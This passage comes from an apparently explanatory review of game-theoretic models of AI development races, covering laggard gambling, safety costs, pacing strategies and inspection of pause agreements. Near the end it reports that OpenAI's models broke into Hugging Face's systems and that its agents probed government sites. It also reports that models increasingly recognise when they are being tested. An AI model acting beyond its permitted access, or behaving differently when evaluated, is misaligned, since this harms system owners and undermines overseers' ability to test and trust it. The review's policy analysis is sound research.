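| Level-2 state, level-2 version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first deployment did nothing. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random.

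The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so e is still enmity. Stafford and colleagues assume e is below 1.

### Why a capable laggard gambles

Suppose that the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. To simplify, suppose also that the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, so that waiting is worth −e. If it deploys once and then waits, it gets −1 with probability δ₀ and is back at −e with probability σ₁. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. It therefore expects −δ₀ − σ₁e, which is better than −e when

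e(1 − σ₁) > δ₀.

With the numbers in the table, δ₀ is 0.11. At an enmity of 0.9, the left side is 0.126, which is more than δ₀, so the laggard gambles. At 0.6, it is 0.084, so the laggard waits.

At either level of enmity, the gamble is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. But at an enmity of 0.9, the laggard still gains on average by taking it, because a disaster is only 0.1 worse for the laggard than losing, while winning is 0.9 better. A 3 percent chance of gaining 0.9 outweighs an 11 percent chance of losing 0.1.

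A laggard with weaker technology has less reason to gamble on deploying it. If low-tech performance is 0.12 instead of 0.14, a laggard that deploys wins only 1 percent of the time, and the gamble is worthwhile only if enmity is above about 0.92.

Now suppose that the laggard reaches level 2. Two tied states that both wait for level 3 will each win half the time, so waiting is worth −e/2 instead of −e. A tied state can also deploy the level-1 version at the lower risk, δ₁. By the same reasoning as before, it prefers this to waiting when

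e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁.

In the example, 2δ₁ is 0.02, so tied states deploy the level-1 version whether enmity is 0.6 or 0.9. They don't deploy the level-2 version because, although this would let a state deploy before its rival, it would raise the chance of disaster from 1 to 11 percent and the chance of winning only from 13 to 14 percent.

Catching up thus gives a state both a safer way to compete and more to lose. Having more to lose would alone stop the gambling in this example. If the level-1 version were still as risky as before, a tied state would deploy it only if e(1 − σ₁) exceeded 0.22. That is impossible with low-tech performance at 0.14, so both states would wait for level 3.

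### From far behind to level

Stafford and colleagues solve the full model, in which a laggard that waits may catch up and the leader responds to the laggard's actions. When the model has several equilibria, they use the one with the lowest disaster risk. They prove that the same quantity, e(1 − σ₁), determines whether the gap or the tie is more dangerous. The proof requires δ₁ to be low, δ₀ to be in a middle range, and knowledge to grow either slowly enough or fast enough. Under these conditions, a threshold τ divides the cases as follows.

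| Value of e(1 − σ₁) | Laggard | Tied states | More dangerous position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2δ₁ or less | Waits | Wait | Neither, because there is no risk |
| Above 2δ₁, up to τ | Waits | Deploy the safer version | Tie |
| Above τ | Gambles | Deploy the safer version | Gap |

In the example, where α is 1 percent, the threshold is about 0.11, very close to the simplified answer. With low-tech performance at 0.14, the laggard starts to gamble when enmity reaches about 0.79.

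The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, if even partial deployment is risky enough, tied states deploy nothing, so a tie carries no risk.

The next table gives the probability that the example race ends in disaster from different starting positions, with the leader always at level 2. The lowest level in Stafford and colleagues' model is 1, so the top row adds one below it, at which a state has nothing to deploy.

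| Laggard's position | e = 0.1 | e = 0.6 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to deploy | 0% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| One level behind | 0% | 6.7% | 40.7% |
| Level with the leader | 0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, a distant laggard adds little danger. The risk rises to about 41 percent once the laggard has something to deploy, then falls to about 7 percent when the laggard catches up. Gambling raises a laggard's chance of winning from about 2.5 to 11 percent. The same reduction in a lead can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on where the laggard starts. People may react similarly to being behind, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found more unsafe choices among participants who were behind.

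At an enmity of 0.6, the risk never falls as the laggard catches up. A tie is more dangerous than a gap, as the theorem predicts, but the last step to a tie adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk.

The difference can be much larger with other numbers. Stafford and colleagues have another example in which enmity is only 0.3, knowledge grows quickly, and the level-2 version does nothing only 5 percent of the time. If full deployment has an 18 percent risk of disaster, the level-2 version wins 77 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the safer version. A laggard waits, and the leader deploys the safer version. But in a tie both states deploy the level-2 version, because a state that holds back will almost certainly lose to a rival that doesn't. The disaster risk is then about 19 percent in a tie and 9 percent in a gap. (If the risk of full deployment fell to 16 percent, both states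 would use it even in the gap, so safer technology can make this race more dangerous.)

Tied states hold back in the first example because their riskiest version gives them hardly any better chance of winning than a much safer one. Equal rivals may still cut corners where doing so brings a large advantage, as they do in the older model.

Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries could do about a dangerous laggard. They could help it catch up, so that it no longer needs to gamble, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Both are risky if nobody knows exactly how capable the laggard is. Helping a hopeless laggard only part of the way could move it from the top row of the table to the middle one. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model lower enmity never increases the risk.

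### Why the leader may hurry too

A laggard that gambles also gives the leader a reason to deploy early, because if the leader wins now, the laggard never gets another chance to cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare early deployment with a preventive attack, in which a state starts a war because it expects to be in a worse position later.

In the example with an enmity of 0.9, the leader can deploy its safer version this period or wait. Deploying raises its expected payoff by only about 0.003 if the laggard always waits while behind, but by about 0.061, or twenty times as much, if the laggard gambles. The leader would deploy the safer version in either case here, but under other conditions it switches to its riskiest version to end the race sooner.

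This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the American military's rapid move to faster aircraft during the Second World War, when flying accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people. A rival had no reason to hurry to prevent those accidents. When the model is changed to make risks private in this way, a capable laggard still gambles if enmity is high, and their theorem about gaps and ties still holds. The gap's danger therefore doesn't come from the leader's wish to prevent a disaster.

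### No safe level, and a third state

States have a reason to wait for level 3, but waiting should be less attractive if no version will ever be completely safe. Stafford and colleagues test this by making full deployment at level 3 as risky as at the other levels, though more likely to win. The model then has a large gap (levels 3 and 1) as well as a small one (levels 3 and 2). Compared with the small gap and the tie, the large gap is the most dangerous when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest when either is low.

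When the model is extended to three states, one leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement if enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest if both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. A policy based only on the gap between the top two states would miss this, because the third may be the one that gambles.

A three-way tie is less stable than a two-way tie. If three equal states all wait for level 3, each expects to lose two thirds of the time instead of half. By the reasoning used for two states, the level of enmity needed to make one of them deploy early then falls from 2δ₁ to 1.5δ₁. Stafford and colleagues suspect that extra competitors would increase the risk for this reason.

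### Why other models disagree about the gap

Roussel and colleagues also describe a case, which they call Subversion, in which the leader is careful and the laggard is not. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a small chance to overtake. The gap between them still makes the race safer.

Suppose a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good, the loser gets nothing, and decisiveness is 10. Under the model's formulas, two evenly matched states both race, and the disaster risk is 15 percent. If one state is ahead by 0.3, it pauses while the other races. The trailing state then wins about 18 percent of the time, and only those wins can lead to disaster, so the overall risk is just under 3 percent.

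In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard that loses does no damage, and racing is no more dangerous for a laggard than for a leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can cause a disaster in any period before the leader wins, and it understands its technology less well than the leader does. The claim that a trailing rival is more dangerous than an equal one depends on these assumptions. The claim fits technologies that can do great harm without winning the race, such as an autonomous weapon that starts a war by mistake. If only the first superintelligence can cause a disaster, a reckless laggard matters much less.

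Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about middle-sized gaps. In their model, two states choose in each period whether to do AI research, which brings immediate benefits and may eventually lead to a breakthrough that decides the competition. Any research can also cause an accident that harms both. The leader can offer to share some of its older discoveries if the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

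When the immediate benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. When the benefits are larger, even a distant laggard keeps researching unless the leader agrees to share its discoveries in return for the laggard stopping. Such a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of their examples, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of two discoveries, both states accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it is already so likely to win.

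A moderate gap can therefore be the most dangerous position in one model and the only position without a race in the other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model rules out such deals because it considers only strategies that depend on current knowledge levels, so neither state can promise to hold back for as long as the other does. A frustrated laggard would be less worrying if it had something to bargain for and could hold the leader to a promise.

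### Where the finish line is

The three-level model is also limited in what it can show about how risk changes with the gap. Knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so a state can't work harder to catch up or stay ahead. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that a very expensive race might tempt a state to deploy early just to end it, although they expect this to be rare. With so few levels, the model can compare a gap with a tie but can't show how small a gap has to be before the laggard becomes cautious. Using the safest equilibrium also assumes that rivals coordinate on it. At some intermediate levels of temptation to cut corners, each state holds back only if it expects the other to, so a more dangerous equilibrium is also possible.

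Stafford and colleagues think their assumptions about how the race ends are crucial. They assume that a developer can deploy successfully whether it is ahead, level or behind, and that its chance of success doesn't depend on the size of the lead. In races where the leader instead wins by getting so far ahead that the laggard gives up, they expect corner-cutting to be greatest near the point of giving up, because a little extra progress has the most effect there.

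Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, models a race in which two contestants pay a running cost to stay in and only the one currently ahead can win. Each can advance steadily or take a risky route that may bring a sudden jump or a setback. Until it quits, the follower always takes the risky route, however far behind it is and however poor the average result, because steady progress would never close the gap. If the prize is larger or the running cost is lower, the follower stays in the race and keeps taking the risky route from further behind.

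The leader usually advances steadily if the risky route is worse on average. If that route is slightly better on average, but not by enough to justify the uncertainty without a rival, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to quitting. At that point, a lucky jump would drive the follower out, and a setback would probably still leave the leader ahead. Both contestants therefore gamble just before one gives up, much as Stafford and colleagues expected.

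In an older model, from Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, players cannot quit. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead, so falling further behind doesn't make them cautious again. A distant laggard therefore poses little risk only if it has a reason to stop, such as the cost of continuing or, in Stafford and colleagues' model, the fear of causing a disaster for almost no chance of winning.

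In Liu's model, a failed gamble sets back only the contestant that took it, so the follower gambles even when it is almost level. In Stafford and colleagues' model, where a disaster harms every contestant, the follower becomes more careful as it catches up because it has a better chance of winning safely and would lose that chance in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also model a shared disaster, and they similarly find an equilibrium in which a follower races until it catches up and tied firms can then hold back.

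## What safety costs in speed

If precautions neither slowed development nor reduced performance, a narrow lead would give a developer no reason to skip them. The models represent this tradeoff in different ways, and their results differ on whether safety research always makes a race safer.

### Quicker precautions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the capability range µ measures how large differences in skill are relative to the gain from skipping all precautions. The table shows the average disaster risk for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas, as full precautions take less time. It assumes that enmity is 0.5 and that the strongest possible team would finish three months before the weakest possible one if neither took precautions.

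| Time full precautions take | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 0.1 | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 months | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 9 days | 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

As µ approaches 0, differences in skill become trivial next to the gain from skipping precautions, and no team takes any.

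The formula s = Δ/e also shows how much time a leader spends on safety. With a known lead of two weeks and an enmity of 0.5, the leader spends four weeks on precautions, even if the full set would take longer. Quicker precautions therefore make the leader safer without slowing it down. If the full set takes twelve weeks, the leader's safety level is a third. If researchers cut that to six weeks, the level rises to two thirds, and at four weeks the leader is fully safe.

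In this model, tied teams are as sure to drop precautions that take a day as precautions that take a year, because they have no lead to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' version adds luck, which removes this oddity. With a decisiveness of 10 and an enmity of 0.9, tied teams in that version choose a safety level of 0.22. If precautions slowed them only a fifth as much, they would take every precaution.

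Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could change µ much, because the technology largely determines it. They suggested steering research towards approaches in which developers gain little by taking risks.

### When a safer technology tempts racers

Safety research can also make the careless option less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that this can tempt racers to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back, an effect the researchers call *risk compensation*.

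Their example with an enmity of 0.3 shows how this happens. One state starts a level ahead, and the safer version of the technology has a 5 percent risk of disaster. The table shows what happens as researchers make full deployment less risky. Its final column is derived from the model's rules.

| Risk of full deployment | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the safer version if they become tied | 4% |
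| 18% | The leader deploys the safer version and the laggard waits, but both deploy fully if tied | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy fully in every position | 17% |

Below about 20 percent, a tied state prefers the powerful version, which will probably win before its rival can act. The leader then stops waiting too because it has more to fear from the laggard catching up, even though its own safer version is no safer than before. Below about 17 percent, the laggard gambles as well.

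Further improvements reduce the risk, but not enough to make up for the lost caution. Even if full deployment became as safe as the safer version, the race would end in disaster about 5 percent of the time, still more often than when full deployment carried a 22 percent risk.

Safety research helps more reliably when enmity is high. If it cuts the risk of full deployment from 25 to 15 percent, the overall disaster risk rises from about 4 to 16 percent at an enmity of 0.3, but falls from about 27 to 16 percent at 0.6. The more hostile states were already deploying their most powerful versions, so the research could not make them less cautious. High enmity is still never safer than low enmity in this model.

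Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A modest improvement in safety might persuade governments to deploy them while the risk is still large.

### Cheaper computing power

A government or a cloud company could also try to influence safety through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses.

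The effect of the price depends on three numbers. α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety.

If developers are identical, a higher price makes them safer only when

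θ > α/β.

With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19 percent at θ = 0.5. At θ = 1.5 they worsen by about 16 percent, because the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety spending raises it. Cheap computing power is therefore dangerous only if safety gets harder fast enough as performance rises.

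When a government subsidises only one developer, the effect on safety depends on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rival and can spend heavily on safety. This assumes the developer cares only about winning. If it also values getting powerful AI sooner, it may spend the subsidy on speed. Smaller subsidies can reduce safety.

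Jensen and colleagues compare moderate subsidies in an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price. When θ is low, subsidizing the weaker developer is better, because subsidizing the stronger one widens the gap and drives the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, subsidizing the stronger developer is better, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy is best.

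The case for a wider gap is stronger if only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping the more productive developer is then better whenever θ is above −1. Narrowing the gap would be better only if a gain in performance improved the odds of safety by an even larger proportion, which is a demanding condition.

Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy for whichever developer cares more about safety can backfire, because the less careful rival cuts corners to keep up. They checked all these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values and did not prove them in general.

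### When customers pay for safety

A negative θ describes a market in which safety and performance go together. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such commercial incentives directly. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. Both the provider and the agencies can buy extra training data to reduce such errors.

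Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. Suppose two agencies sell nearly identical services, and each has a unit cost equal to half the highest price any customer would pay. If a safety investment cuts one agency's unit cost by a tenth, about 40 percent of its profit gain comes out of its rival's profit under Tsoy's formulas. An agency acting alone still counts that part as a gain, so it invests more than it would if the two were maximising their combined profit.

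The provider may invest too little because its negotiated fees do not capture all the benefit to the agencies. AI laboratories resemble the provider more than the travel agencies, so the encouraging half of the result mostly applies to other firms. The main model also has only one provider, so it does not include a race between laboratories.

Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a language model less useful. Researchers call such a loss of usefulness an *alignment tax*, and Tsoy argues that developers can avoid it, for example by mixing in data that preserve the model's other abilities. Errors in this market also cause only small losses, which fall on the firm responsible. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the race models.

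### What precautions cost AI companies

Some safety work delays a release, while some only costs money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows that which of these happens can depend on what a laboratory gives up for safety. In the starting scenario, a laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and reaches the end of a dangerous period of development in 18 months. Moving computing power from capability research to safety slows progress, but moving it from customers worsens their service without delaying any capability.

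Gan assumes that halving research computing power slows research by about 30 percent, and the laboratory's total computing power keeps growing, so halving the research share delays the end by only 4.1 months. By the same formula, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent, entirely out of capability research's share, would add a delay of about two and a half weeks. That delay is a small part of a year's lead but longer than a two-week lead.

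Taking the computing power from customers avoids the delay, but in a real race, dissatisfied customers might leave for a rival. Gan's model doesn't include this risk because it contains only one laboratory.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives one of the few figures for a real company, based on a single week of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Even if all that money had gone to research, safety's 6 percent would be less than $600 million.

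This share measures how much Anthropic puts into safety, not how much full safety would require. A developer that skipped most precautions would also report a low share. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing, so the share probably reflects the race as well as the technology.

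OpenAI's safety measures have taken time as well as computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons why OpenAI slowed down in August 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold.

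Even a pause in training does not necessarily delay the next product. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The delay may therefore appear only months later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes another pause, the company's second in three months.

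The new monitoring is a continuing cost, adding about 20 percent to the computing bill for the work it covers. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not pass this on to customers. If OpenAI finds the extra computing power elsewhere, monitoring need not slow research. If that computing power had to come out of a fixed research budget, and monitoring covered everything, research would have a sixth less computing power. Under Gan's assumption about the pace of research, that would slow research by about 9 percent.

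Extra safeguards can allow a release to go ahead when tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Developers may therefore need more time to get the same assurance from tests, which would lower µ in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

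Safety work might even bring a release forward if a company would otherwise hold the model back. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies could safely release the strongest models they have built. Better safeguards would help such a company get a product to market, and a close rival gives it more reason to develop them. But the employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that can use an unsafe model to speed up its own research still gains something by skipping precautions, even if it never sells the model.

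## Models in which rivals can hold back

A developer that needs more time for safety work could slow down, and its rivals could slow down with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team moves only once, so none can respond to a rival's slowdown. Several newer models let developers pause, change speed or make agreements. In some of them, rivals can keep holding back most easily when they are equally far along.

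### Keeping pace with safety knowledge

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. During that time it can happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because systems that are already too capable stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

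A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that adds 0.1 to its capability earns about 22 percent more. If its rival also adds 0.1, the firm still earns about 11 percent more than before.

Under the *pacing strategy*, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it is level with its rival. A leader that has reached the safety limit may slow to speed g and let its rival catch up. Level firms at the limit then advance together at speed g, with no risk of disaster. If level firms are already past the limit, they pause until safety knowledge catches up, unless the wait would be too long to be worthwhile. Under the *racing strategy*, a firm develops at full speed in every position.

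The equilibrium strategy depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety limit the same value as it has under the actual rate. The actual rate may rise as the race goes on.

| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Cannot last |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

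A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time. If it slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, it falls by only (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, slowing down is not worth it even if the rival also slows. Between the cutoffs, it is worth it only if the rival also slows. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

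Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, and so does faster progress in safety. In the example above, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the second from 1 to 0.4. Faster progress in safety can also make racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the fall in the cutoffs.

### Why a leader may wait

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader is exactly at the safety limit and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to speed g, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. The table gives the leader's expected payoff as a multiple of its current rate of profit. The last figure follows from the model's formulas.

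| Leader's choice | Once the firms are level | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races | They never become level | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows down | Both pace | 0.370 |

If the rival always races, slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5 percent, because the leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, slowing down is worth about 7 percent more to the leader than racing. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do once they are tied.

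A smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait, because in this example its profit stops growing until the follower catches up, and a long wait uses up the gains from pacing. By the same formulas, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever than by slowing down immediately. Under the rule s = Δ/e, by contrast, a longer lead allows more safety. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, slowing down is better than racing forever no matter how long the lead is.

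The follower's sprint is part of the equilibrium, because the leader would have less reason to wait if the follower took its time. The sprint is harmless because it stays within the safety limit.

Even under the pacing strategy, level firms in the same example race if they are more than about 0.6 past the safety limit. Between the cutoffs, the model doesn't make pacing more likely than racing, although both firms would prefer pacing if they started level at the limit. The model assumes that safety knowledge arrives at the same speed during a race. If firms moved staff from safety to capability work, g would fall and both cutoffs would rise.

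Firms could agree to pace, and to race forever if either broke away. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat keeps firms that are level at the safety limit pacing if pacing is at least as good for them as racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so the threat does not let firms pace permanently at any lower level of danger.

### What a hidden lead does

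In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag L separates a system's internal use from its release. During this lag, the rival can't see the new capability, and the capability brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race for L units of time before its rival notices. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and the rival can never close the gap because both firms now develop at full speed.

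Suppose the numbers are as above, except that the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is past the safety limit. Pacing is then worth 0.4. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. The two options are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, which would give the developer that breaks away a lead of 0.30 and earnings about 36 percent higher than if its rival were level. With any longer lag, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, but above the upper cutoff it can remain one whatever the lag.

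Anything that reveals internal progress sooner can therefore help firms hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the firms, for example staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

In the one-move models, knowing a rival's capability sometimes adds risk, because racers that know they are close cut their precautions and no one can respond. When firms can respond, each can use this knowledge to check whether the other is still keeping to the slower pace. A published test score could have both effects, because two firms could learn from it that they are nearly level and that neither has abandoned the slower pace. The second effect is useful only if a firm can react before the other has built a lasting lead.

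### When stopping is permanent

Pacing depends on being able to speed up again, which firms can't do in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Each of the two firms advances at full speed until it stops permanently. Only the leader's capability creates danger, and the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

A firm keeps advancing as long as the growth in its profit from further progress exceeds the rate of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper limit is where it would stop if its rival were level and about to stop too.

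In one example, the two firms divide a market according to their capabilities, and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and rises as they advance. If the market is moderately competitive, the lower limit is about 1.9 and the upper limit, where the disaster rate is 0.8, is about 3.5. If capability had no effect on market shares, both limits would be about 1.0. A firm therefore advances much further, despite the danger, when its rival is level than when its rival is distant. This follows from an assumption that a rival's progress never reduces, and may increase, the proportional gain from a firm's own progress.

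Fudenberg and Koh also prove that firms that stop at different times always stop short of the upper limit, while firms that stop together always reach it. Firms that are level with each other can't stop together earlier, because each would gain by continuing alone once the other had stopped. In the pacing model, stopping together can be safe because a firm that continues alone soon faces a rival that can speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms in their own model could restart, they too could agree to stop earlier, because the threat of renewed racing would hold them to the agreement.

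Firms may keep racing until disaster if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In another example, a race between two firms brings disaster after one unit of time on average. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units on average to learn that its rival has stopped. This threshold is so high because the firms discount the future slowly, which makes continued safe profits worth far more than a short period of growth.

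Distrust makes the requirement stricter. If each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, and the other numbers stay the same, faster news has an uneven effect.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What two willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| Somewhat more than 2.3 | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | Both race until disaster |
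| Less than about 0.56 | One stops first and the other follows when it finds out, though both may still race until disaster |

When a firm is slow to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting to find out is very risky, so it may as well stop immediately. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less risky, and each firm then waits for the other. Only when news is faster still is a firm better off stopping first and letting its rival follow. Even when news is almost instant, two firms willing to stop might race until disaster in up to 30 percent of cases if they trust each other this little. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore remove the restraint it was meant to support, at least between rivals that trust each other very little.

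### A pause between a leader and a laggard

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once whether to race or pause, so it can't punish the other, but it can still base its choice on what it expects the other to do. The next table uses their formulas for a race with a decisiveness of 10, in which the loser gets nothing. It gives the cost of a disaster relative to the value of a safe win.

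| Cost of a disaster | Level states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 2, evenly matched states could avoid all risk by pausing together, but if they don't trust each other, they race and accept a 15 percent risk of disaster. When the gap between them is 0.2, the state that is behind races whatever the leader does, and the risk is about 6 percent.

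When the cost of disaster is 5, the gap has a clearer advantage. The leader now prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to pause if the leader does. A mutual pause is therefore the only equilibrium, whereas evenly matched states still need some way to assure each other that they will pause. Closing the gap makes a safe outcome possible at a lower cost of disaster, from about 1.6 instead of 3.6, but it also makes a race possible again when that cost is between 3.6 and 8.9.

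These states don't have to worry about secret development, which is the main problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In its model, two countries agree to pause capability research, and each pays for inspections that might catch the other breaking the agreement.

In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower progresses mostly by absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer. The leader therefore has up to twelve months to discover a secret programme and respond.

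The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's capability changes. Both keep adding computer chips, so a programme launched later would move faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it broke away a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it did so after two years.

Gan then works out how much inspection the agreement needs. In the example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, open racing is worth 1, and an unanswered breakaway is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. A country that is caught in time goes back to open racing. A 32 percent chance of being caught is just enough to remove the temptation, because cheating is then worth about 2.5 on average (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1), the same as keeping the agreement. Inspections this good would deter a calculating rival, but a reckless one that cheated anyway would still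 succeed 68 percent of the time.

When the response time is shorter, inspections must be more intensive to keep that chance at 32 percent. Once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months in the main scenario, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. The table shows how this timing changes when the rivals are more alike.

| Rival's position | Response time at the start | Agreement can last until |
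|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, relying mostly on the leader's ideas | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, with equal computing power | 4.4 months | It can't begin |
| Level, if a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| Level, if a 6-month lead would be decisive | 6 months | It can't begin |
| Level, if any lead would be decisive | None | It can't begin |

A smaller gap between rivals usually makes the agreement harder to sustain, and so does a rival that can make fast progress on its own. If any lead is decisive, no amount of inspection can protect an agreement between equals, because a country that secretly advances immediately takes the lead.

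This seems to contradict the pacing model, in which equals are best placed to hold back, but the two models make different assumptions about what a lead is worth. In the pacing model, a small lead earns a firm only a little more, so a prompt response from its rival removes most of the gain from cheating. In Gan's model, a country that is overtaken loses its strategic position. If instead only the final level of AI mattered, secretly overtaking the paused leader would not be decisive in the main scenario, because the follower would still reach that level second. Once ahead, it would have no more ideas to absorb, and its own research is slow.

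The end date also depends on terms the countries could change. Halving the price of inspections would extend the main agreement to month 31.8 and allow an agreement to begin with the rival that has equal computing power. If the countries also committed to equal safety research during the pause, each would have more to lose by breaking the agreement. In one illustration, Gan finds the agreement could then last until month 25.5.

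### Races in which nobody holds back

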